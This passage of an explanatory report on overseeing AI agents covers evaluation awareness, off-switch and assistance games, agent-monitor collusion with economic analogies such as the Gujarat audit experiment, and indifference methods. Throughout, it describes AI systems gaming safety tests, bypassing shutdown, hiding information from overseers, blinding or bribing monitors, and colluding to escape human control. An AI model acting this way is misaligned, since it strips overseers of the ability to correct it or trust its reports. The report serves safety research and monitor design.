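Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that this ability increases with each generation of models. More capable models are better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

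Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the prompts, but not that they act on it.

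Some models appear to cheat less when they are told they are being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment where they could cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent in Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a check that Fable 5.2 knows about would badly underestimate how often it cheats when it thinks nobody is measuring.

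Other findings are more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models in their settings very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, although the researchers treat this as a lower bound on how often the models were aware of one.

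Awareness of a test does not always improve behaviour, either. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real coding work. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse on the test. Their beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether they noticed it. They succeeded in 61 percent of attempts where they correctly guessed its purpose, but in only 23 percent of those where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the results suggest that if a model knows about a check but not what it is for, the check may overstate or understate how well the model behaves in real work.

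A monitor of real work is easier to hide than a test in one respect, because real work contains no artificial details to notice. But developers publish descriptions of their monitoring, and a model may read them in training or on the web. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, and that this would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. Designers should therefore assume that a capable agent knows it may be monitored. They have a better chance of hiding details, such as which conditions they have withheld, but each halt may reveal some of them.

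Keeping a monitor secret also does little to protect it if it is used during training. If attempts that the monitor halts score 0, reinforcement learning will favour attempts with flaws that the monitor misses, even if the model never detects that there is a monitor.

Hiding the monitor has a drawback even if the agent never discovers it, because a monitor cannot deter an agent that does not know about it. In the release example, an agent that expects no inspection has no reason to test or repair anything, so 60 flawed releases in a thousand get past the monitor. An agent that knows about the monitor repairs every flaw if blinding is less attractive to it than repair, but if blinding is more attractive, all 300 flawed releases ship. In this example, hiding the monitor is better only if designers cannot make blinding less attractive than repair.

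## Why an agent that shares human goals may still interfere with oversight

The release agent has a reason to interfere with its monitor because its objective gives a flawed release the full 100 points. Giving the agent the same goal as the people it works for would remove this reason, since it would gain nothing by getting a harmful release past them. But in several mathematical models, an agent with exactly the same goal as a human still does best by bypassing her off switch or hiding information from her.

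### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a human who can switch off a robot and a robot that can disable the switch. The robot is considering one action, which has utility U for the human. It wants to maximise her utility but is uncertain about U, while she knows what U is. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
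- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only if U is at least 0, so waiting has an expected utility of E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, its expected value is at least max(E[U], 0). Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

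*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from not booking the hotel when Alice would dislike it.

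The argument for waiting fails if the off switch carries no information about U, the utility of the action. Suppose lightning might switch the robot off, and the action goes ahead with probability p whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U], the value of acting at once, and 0, the value of switching off.

### A human who makes mistakes

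A real human's judgment falls somewhere between that of a perfect judge and a lightning strike that shuts the agent off at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They derive a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) the rate at which it rises with U. Let C be the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

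Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

The robot waits when the first term is larger than the second. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human is good at telling better actions from worse ones. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random.

Designers could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss of usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

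Neth shows that even a small error rate can stop a confident agent from deferring. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε. In the hotel example above, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob still does better by asking unless Alice is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time. Now suppose Rob is 90 percent sure that she will like the hotel, with her utility equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob will book without asking if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which the agent stops asking.

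Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, even if she is wrong 2 percent of the time, as long as it could still book the hotel after she said no. It loses by deferring because that makes her answer binding. Similarly, an agent might welcome a monitor's advice but resist giving the monitor the power to halt it.

One could argue that Rob is right not to ask, because if its confidence is justified, a refusal from Alice is more likely to be a mistake than a sign that she dislikes the hotel. Neth answers that people want an off switch because they may have specified the agent's goal badly, and that specifying its initial beliefs about their preferences is presumably just as hard. An agent that starts with badly mistaken beliefs could be very confident about a harmful plan, and would then ignore the people who could correct it.

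Neth also argues that an agent may not value learning, because it may not meet the assumptions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact conditionalisation also takes an impractical amount of computation in general, so a realistic agent may doubt that it will update correctly. Any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. The argument about mistaken answers is more troubling because it applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions.

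In the Off-Switch Game, the robot can learn about U, the human's utility for its proposed action, only from whether the human switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, get the information that way, and then decide for itself whether to act.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the Off-Switch Game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the human is rational and has the same payoff as the agent, but each has information the other lacks.

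In one of their examples, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

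| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, the human expects an average of −1 from code of unknown type, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects +2 and approves. The average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Legacy code then yields 3 or −1 and modern code yields 0 or 5, which raises the average to 1.75. This is the best the pair can achieve, and it requires the agent to bypass her half the time.

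The agent can always defer to the human without loss if its observations are a garbled version of hers, meaning that she could reproduce them, at least statistically, by adding noise to her own. If S is the state of the world and O_H and O_A are what the human and the agent observe, the condition is P(O_A | O_H, S) = P(O_A | O_H). The agent then knows nothing useful that the human does not, so she can make any decision at least as well as the two of them together. Conversely, an agent need never defer to a human whose observations are a garbled version of its own. This is worrying for oversight because the agents that people most want to be able to stop may well know more than their overseers.

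It might seem to follow that giving the human better information would make the agent defer more. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

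If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. For type A code, asking her yields 0, 0 and 3 on the three versions, a total of 3. Running the code without asking yields 1, −2 and 3, a total of 2. The agent therefore asks about type A, and it also asks about type B. The average payoff over the six cases is 1.

If she sees the full version number, she can tell 1.1 from 1.0. If the agent asks about everything, she now approves on 1.1, because the +3 for type B outweighs the −2 for type A. But for type A code, asking her yields 0, −2 and 3, a total of 1. The agent does better by asking only about type B and running type A without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Her better information improves her decisions about type B but worsens them for type A, because she can't see which type the code is.

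This suggests letting the agent tell her what it has observed. If it can communicate all of it, it can always defer. In the first example, she would then approve only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can make the agent defer less. In some games, adding a single possible message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

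An invented example shows how this can happen. The agent has code of type X, Y or Z, the human has one of three computers, and all nine combinations are equally likely:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +4 | −2 | +4 |
| Computer 2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

If the agent can't send messages, it does best by always asking. The human approves on computers 1 and 2, and the average payoff is 12/9, or about 1.33. If the agent can send one of two messages when it asks, the messages can't distinguish all three types of code, so the best average from always asking is 14/9. But if it runs X without asking, it has to ask only about Y and Z, and two messages are enough to tell the human which one it has. The average rises to 15/9, even though the agent now sometimes runs X on computer 3. With three messages, the agent can go back to always asking, and the average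 is 16/9.

An agent that bypasses the human only when this gets her the best payoff may still act against her wishes. In the version of their paper published at the 2025 AAAI conference, Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. She might, for instance, want to make the decision herself. An agent that maximised an incomplete payoff would then avoid shutdown at the expense of whatever the payoff left out.

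### Hiding information for the human's benefit

In all these games, what the human observes is fixed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) let the agent change what she observes. They say an action interferes with her observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her more information. They find three reasons why an agent that shares her goals might interfere.

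The agent may interfere to convey something the human doesn't know. Suppose she asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics processors. Some versions are incompatible with her other software, but only the agent knows which. If the agent can't send her a message, it does best by removing the incompatible versions from the list, so that she picks one that works.

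This motive to interfere can remain even if the human plays optimally, but it disappears if the agent has no private information or can tell the human everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes time and people may misunderstand it, so being able to send text messages may not remove the motive in practice.

Whether the shortened list hides anything from her depends on what she knows about the agent. If she knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list gives her more useful information than the full one would. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference when interference is judged by the agent's whole policy. But a monitor without knowledge of the policy can detect only that entries are missing.

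The second motive is to find out what the human wants. In another example, a human picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made them. The agent will later have to choose a computer for her, but doesn't know her preferences. If both computers on offer have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only the weaker preference. The agent can learn the stronger preference by making one of the computers look as if it has graphics processors.

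This motive disappears if she plays optimally, because she can use her choice as a code. For example, she could pick the first computer to mean that she prefers graphics processors. Such a code is implausible unless she and the agent have agreed on it beforehand. The motive also disappears if she can tell the agent what she prefers.

The third motive is to help a human who makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings of a command. The wrong setting is worth 0 and the right one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show her a full manual with the exact values or a summary that shows only which setting is better. Her choices follow Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of human error in which mistakes are more common when less is at stake. In Emmons and colleagues' version, she picks an option worth v over one worth 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

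With the summary, the human expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98.2 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average payoff falls to 3.86, so the agent does slightly better by withholding the manual. The agent would not have this motive if the human were perfectly rational. Giving them a way to share private information would not remove the motive, because neither has any in this example.

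Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which interference has a drawback. A human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, and the agent sees the second for some of them. The agent can hide up to four products from her, and does best by hiding those with the lowest second numbers. This steers her away from products with low second numbers, but may hide one with a high first number.

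When the agent could see two of the second numbers and the human chose almost at random, the agent's best strategy was to hide four products, which amounted to choosing for her. When her choices were less random, it did best to hide fewer. An agent that could see none of the second numbers made things worse by hiding products, while agents that could see more of the numbers did better by hiding more products. The game involved no real people or language models, but it shows that an agent can have more reason to interfere when it knows more.

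### Vigilance

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what has to be true of both the agent and the human for shutdown to protect her. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given the information she has, letting it continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
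- **Caution:** shutting it down would not leave her worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome with utility 0. This stops the agent from making itself indispensable.

Such an agent provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown given what she knows, and the agent obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

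An agent can learn what the human wants and still not be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still shuts down whenever she would want it to, because it has worked out her preferences. But if her preferences changed and she just wanted it to obey her, it would fail to do so. They prove that the agent's obedience and the human's vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for the agent to remain at least as good as shutdown when the human's values and behaviour change, provided that the change does not make the human less vigilant.

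Vigilance depends on the information the human has, but she does not need to be well informed to be vigilant. Suppose, in the release example, that a sound release is worth 100 to her, a flawed one is worth −100, and the agent hides all evidence of flaws. A release is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, so she can let every release through and still be vigilant. If a flawed release were worth −300, the average would be −20, and she would have to stop every release to be vigilant. She would therefore need to know that a clean record from this agent is not evidence that a release is sound. If she trusted the record, she would let the releases through and would not be vigilant.

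Designers can't directly program an agent to ensure vigilance, because vigilance is defined in terms of what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify that might as well tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate them, but leave open whether these would be close enough to vigilance.

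### How far the models apply

All of these models except Carey and Everitt's assume that the agent and the human have the same payoff. They can therefore be used to prove that an agent with good goals may still interfere with a monitor, but not to measure how often it would. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question whether examples like theirs are common in the real world.

A monitor may not be able to tell an agent that shares human goals from one that does not, because a log with missing entries can look the same whether the agent removed them to help or to hide a flaw. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would help with an agent that means well, but an agent trying to hide a flaw would have no reason to disclose its interference.

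## Collusion between the agent and its monitor

A monitor that colludes with the agent recognises the flaw but doesn't report it. Other monitors miss the flaw because the agent has hidden the evidence from them or because they share the agent's blind spot. Better evidence would help if the agent has hidden the flaw, and a differently trained monitor might not have the same blind spot, but a colluding monitor needs a reason to report the flaw.

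Designers could look for collusion by showing the monitor the same flawed release twice, once labelled as the agent's work and once as a stranger's. If the monitor reports the flaw only in the stranger's version, it can recognise the flaw but didn't report it in the agent's. That could be collusion, but the monitor might also honestly trust the agent more than the stranger.

### Tirole's supervisor

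Tirole's economics paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; final version 1986) models an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work and chooses how much effort to put in. A supervisor produces nothing but learns something about that effort. The principal employs both and sees only the outcome and the supervisor's report.

In his main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal knows that the pieces have arrived but can't make pay depend on their true quality. The engineer can understate the number of faults, if necessary by forging evidence.

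If no money or favours can pass secretly between the engineer and the worker, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. But if secret transfers are possible, the worker can offer the engineer a share of the pay that a bad report would take away, and an engineer on a fixed wage gains by accepting. Tirole expects that most of these secret transfers will not be money.

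To make the arrangement collusion-proof, the principal has to ensure that the monitor gains more by reporting a flaw than the agent can give it for staying silent. Suppose the monitor has found a flaw in the software release, and a halt would lose the agent 100 points. The agent would then give up at most 100 points for the monitor's silence. Suppose also that half of any transfer is lost, because a favour is worth less to the monitor than what the agent gives up to provide it. The monitor can then receive at most 50 points, so it will report the flaw if it gains more than 50 by reporting.

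In general, if silence is worth V to the agent and a fraction k of any transfer arrives, the monitor's gain from reporting, w, must satisfy

w > kV

A very large reward for reporting creates a different problem. If the agent can add flaws, it could agree with the monitor to put one into a sound release, have the monitor report it, and share the reward. The agent would give up 100 points, so the scheme only works if the monitor can get at least 100 points to it. Half of any transfer is lost, so the reward would have to be at least 200. A reward between 50 and 200 therefore prevents both schemes.

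This range shrinks as less of each transfer is lost, and it disappears when k reaches 1, because the monitor must then gain more than 100 to report a real flaw and less than 100 to have no interest in a planted one. Tirole finds something close to this in the example of the faulty pieces. With perfect side payments, the supervisor goes from providing all the information at little cost to providing none at any price, and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

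He notes that this result is extreme. If the principal can later observe something related to the true quality, the supervisor's pay can depend on that instead of on the report alone. For a software release, designers could score the monitor partly on the faults that users later run into, so that staying silent about them lowers its score. This would work less well for a flaw that takes years to show, or one that does irreversible harm before anyone can score the monitor.

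Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier, because each side can return favours over time. He suggests this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. His evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise is mostly informal. It includes the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public bodies, where foremen mostly sided with their employees and it was hard to get information from them about their shops.

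The monitor can also agree not to look for flaws. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In ex post collusion, the supervisor and agent misrepresent what supervision found. In ex ante collusion, the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The paper shows that the principal can ignore ex ante collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Only ex post collusion fits the definition used here, because a monitor that never looked has seen no flaw. But rewarding the monitor for reporting flaws it knows about may not be enough if it can avoid learning about them.

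### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In many industries, companies choose and pay the auditors who inspect them, so an auditor who reports problems may lose a client. The Indian state of Gujarat has had such a system since 1996 for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

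The usual system's rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and auditing a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and randomly selected 233 for a new one with four changes:

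- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

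The independent engineers back-checked some of the plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the engineers measured the same pollutant, 59 percent of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

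The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, and auditors at plants under the new system still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

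About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the usual system and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

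The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. Only the bonus has some separate evidence. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This evidence is weaker than the main results because it depends on assumptions about how pollution was already changing.

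A second trial by the same researchers suggests that inspecting more often is not enough. In preliminary results, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports that roughly doubling government inspections, from two to four per plant each year, led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty. An AI agent's monitor may have a similarly weak effect if its reports go into a queue and rarely lead to the agent being stopped.

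Some of the false reports were probably not collusion in the sense used here, because an auditor who sells a report without measuring anything hasn't seen the flaw. An auditor who measures high pollution and reports a low figure has seen it and concealed it. The experiment didn't establish how many auditors did each. The package gave both kinds of auditor a reason to change, since a back-check can expose an invented reading as well as an altered one.

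### When the monitor is an AI model

A company can repeat the mistake of Gujarat's audit system if it tries several monitoring models and keeps the one that interrupts its agents least. This selection favours lenient models, even if none of them is disposed to please anyone. A team that is judged on how many tasks its agents finish should therefore not choose the monitor for those agents.

How designers reward the monitor also matters. If they train an agent and its monitor together and reward both for finished tasks, the monitor earns more reward by letting flawed work through. They could instead score the monitor on how accurate its verdicts are in cases where they already know the answer. The Gujarat bonus similarly depended on agreement with the back-checks. A bonus for every alarm would have encouraged false ones, and could have let auditors demand money from plants for a clean report.

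Pay is harder to carry over from human auditors to AI monitors. An auditor can spend a bonus on almost anything, but a model has a reason to earn points only if its objective depends on them. Instructions that promise a model 60 points for reporting a flaw may have no effect, even though 60 exceeds the threshold of 50. Developers can use rewards in training to make honest reports more likely in the cases they train on, but they still have to find out whether the monitor behaves the same way when the agent has much more at stake.

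A monitor may also collude without a bribe. Suppose it shares the release agent's goal and so also scores 100 when the release ships. It then gains 100 by staying silent, and none of that is lost in a transfer. Designers would have to make reporting worth more than 100 to it, twice as much as for a monitor that cares only about its own payments.

Such a monitor could get its goal from similar training, or it could be the same model in a different role. Two copies with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour, may not need to communicate to collude. If the agent would stay silent in the monitor's place, it can expect the monitor to stay silent too. Assigning monitors at random, as in Gujarat, would achieve little here, because every monitor would be another copy.

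Panickssery and colleagues (2024) report that language models acting as evaluators can recognise and favour their own output. This is a bias rather than an agreement to collude, and the models studied are now old, but it is a reason not to let a model judge its own work.

### Whether advanced systems would collude

K. Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes this case for systems that answer questions, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts it with comments from 2025. He aims to get reliable answers without trusting any single system, by having systems compete to propose answers and find faults in each other's.

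According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, know that the others are in the same position, and can succeed without all of them taking part. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, restricting the channels between them, and giving each one only the information it needs. They can also keep the models fixed while the models answer a series of questions, so that each decision is in effect a single move with no memory of earlier cooperation. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to do most of this, since varied proposals and critics improve answers.

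In the release example, having more monitors can prevent collusion. Suppose three monitors all see the flaw, any one of them can stop the release, and each gains only 20 points by reporting. Because half of every transfer is lost, the agent must give up at least 40 points to silence each monitor, or 120 in total. The agent gains only 100 points from their silence, so it would lose by colluding. With a single monitor, a reward of 20 would be too small to prevent collusion, because the agent could silence that monitor for about 40 points.

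This calculation assumes that each monitor needs its own bribe. Three copies of a model whose goals favor shipping the release will all stay silent without one. Independence also matters when monitors stay silent by chance. If each is silent half the time, all three are silent 12.5 percent of the time when their choices are independent, and 50 percent of the time when they always make the same choice.

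*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that capable AI systems would ally against humans even if their goals conflicted with each other. It considers the idea of playing such systems off against one another. If their goals conflict with human goals, they probably conflict with each other too, so designers might be able to arrange incentives so that each system does best by siding with people.

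In an invented example, an agent and its monitor want to use the same resources for different purposes. If the monitor reports the agent, people stop the agent, and the monitor values that outcome at 10. If it stays silent, the two can escape human control and toss a coin for the resources. The monitor values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so silence has an expected value of 50. It colludes with the agent despite their different goals because both prefer the coin toss to continued human control.

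Directly opposed goals would prevent this. If the monitor assigned a value of −100 to the agent winning, the coin toss would be worth 0 to it and it would report the agent. But a monitor that disliked the agent winning less strongly, assigning it a value above −80, would still prefer the coin toss. Designers who can't specify one model's goals precisely will have trouble making two models' goals almost exact opposites.

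The agent could also break the deal and keep everything for itself, leaving the monitor with 0 instead of a 50 percent chance of 100. The monitor therefore colludes only if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the agent will keep its word. Raising the payoff for reporting from 10 to 40 would raise that threshold to 80 percent. People in this position often rely on contracts or reputation. Very capable systems might instead be able to predict each other's behaviour from their code or training, which people might be unable to do.

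This disagreement is largely about whether designers can keep the systems from learning enough about each other to work out whether a deal would hold. Drexler would restrict information and communication to prevent this. His critics expect sufficiently capable systems to get around these restrictions in ways that people did not think of. Their claim is hard to test before such systems exist, but the lack of a proof that collusion is inevitable does not show that designers can prevent it.

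Drexler's argument is also weakest for a single agent with a single monitor. Only two systems need to collude, and they may interact thousands of times. Designers can't stop the agent from communicating with the monitor, because the monitor has to read what the agent produces, and the agent could hide a message in the release. Designers can still start the monitor afresh for each release, use a model from a different developer, and let the monitor send back only a verdict. Drexler's argument is more convincing for a large group of varied critics, any one of which can expose a bad plan.

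### Using a weaker model that people trust

Another option is to monitor a capable agent with a weaker model that developers have more reason to trust. A weaker model may be less able to recognise a hidden message, predict what the agent would do in return, or plan several steps ahead. But it may also understand the agent's work less well, so developers accept more of the monitor's honest mistakes in return for a lower risk of collusion.

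Suppose 300 attempted releases have a flaw. A strong monitor that reports honestly catches 95 percent of these and lets 15 through, while a weak one catches 70 percent and lets 90 through. If the strong monitor colludes, it lets all 300 through. If the chance that it colludes is c, the expected number of flawed releases that ship with the strong monitor is 15 + 285c. This exceeds 90 when c is more than about 26 percent, so the weak monitor is the better choice only if developers think collusion is at least that likely.

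That threshold rises as the agent becomes more capable relative to the weak monitor. If the agent's work becomes so complicated that the weak monitor catches only 30 percent of flaws, the weak monitor is better only if the chance of collusion is above about 68 percent. An agent that knows which flaws the weak monitor misses can lower the catch rate before its work becomes that complicated, by choosing those flaws.

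Developers can measure the weak monitor's honest mistakes in advance by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. The same test is less informative about a strong monitor, which might report every planted flaw and stay silent about a real one. Developers therefore have to estimate c for the strong monitor with little direct evidence, and if the estimate is wrong, every flaw that the agent wants to ship could get through. This favours the weak monitor when a single flawed release could do great harm, as long as it can recognise the flaws that would cause that harm.

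Developers should also not assume that a model is trustworthy because it is weak. An older version of the agent may have picked up the same goals from similar training, and it needs little skill to stay silent about a flaw it has seen.

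## Making a halt cost the agent nothing

An agent can gain from blinding, evading or bribing the monitor because a halt lowers the agent's score. Indifference methods change the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a halt. The monitor's verdict then no longer affects the agent's score, but the monitor can still stop the agent.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

Stuart Armstrong began writing about indifference in 2010, and his basic method is to pay the agent for whatever a halt takes away. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* gives the amount. Suppose an agent has reward R₀ and follows policy π₀, and its designers want to be able to switch it to reward R₁ and policy π₁. The payment is

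V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it can expect. In a halt, R₁ is the reward for shutting down, so the payment brings the agent's total up to what it expected from carrying on. If the agent expects more from the change than from carrying on, the payment is negative, and the agent has no reason to bring the change about. The estimate has to be the agent's own. If an agent expects 120 points from carrying on and its designers assume 100, it still expects to lose 20 from a halt.

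A fixed reward for shutdown would be simpler, but Soares and colleagues prove that it fails if it is too low or too high. In their model, the agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. If the reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to make a press less likely. If it is too high, the agent will sacrifice some to make a press more likely. A reward that initially makes the agent indifferent can also become too low later, for example if the agent wins the lottery and so has more to lose from being shut down.

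They therefore analyse a payment that depends on the agent's first action, a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here U_N scores normal work and U_S scores shutting down properly. Since f does not depend on what the agent does after a press, the agent responds to a press by doing whatever scores best under U_S, which is to shut down. Before a press, it expects the same utility with or without one. Soares and colleagues prove that it will choose its first action exactly as if it believed that nobody would press the button.

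### The release agent with compensation

In the release example, the monitor catches 80 percent of flawed releases, a shipped release scores 100 and a halt scores 0. Compensation raises the score for a halt to 100, less any points the agent has already used up. An agent that has found a flaw then faces these choices:

| What the agent does about the flaw | Expected score without compensation | Expected score with compensation |
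|---|---|---|
| Submits the release as it is | 20 | 100 |
| Blinds the monitor | 95 | 95 |
| Repairs the flaw | 90 | 90 |

The agent no longer has a reason to blind the monitor, but it also has no reason to repair the flaw. Both were ways to avoid an expected loss of 80 points, which it no longer faces. Testing is now worth nothing to the agent, because it scores 100 whether or not it knows about the flaw, so it would skip a test that lowered its score by even one point.

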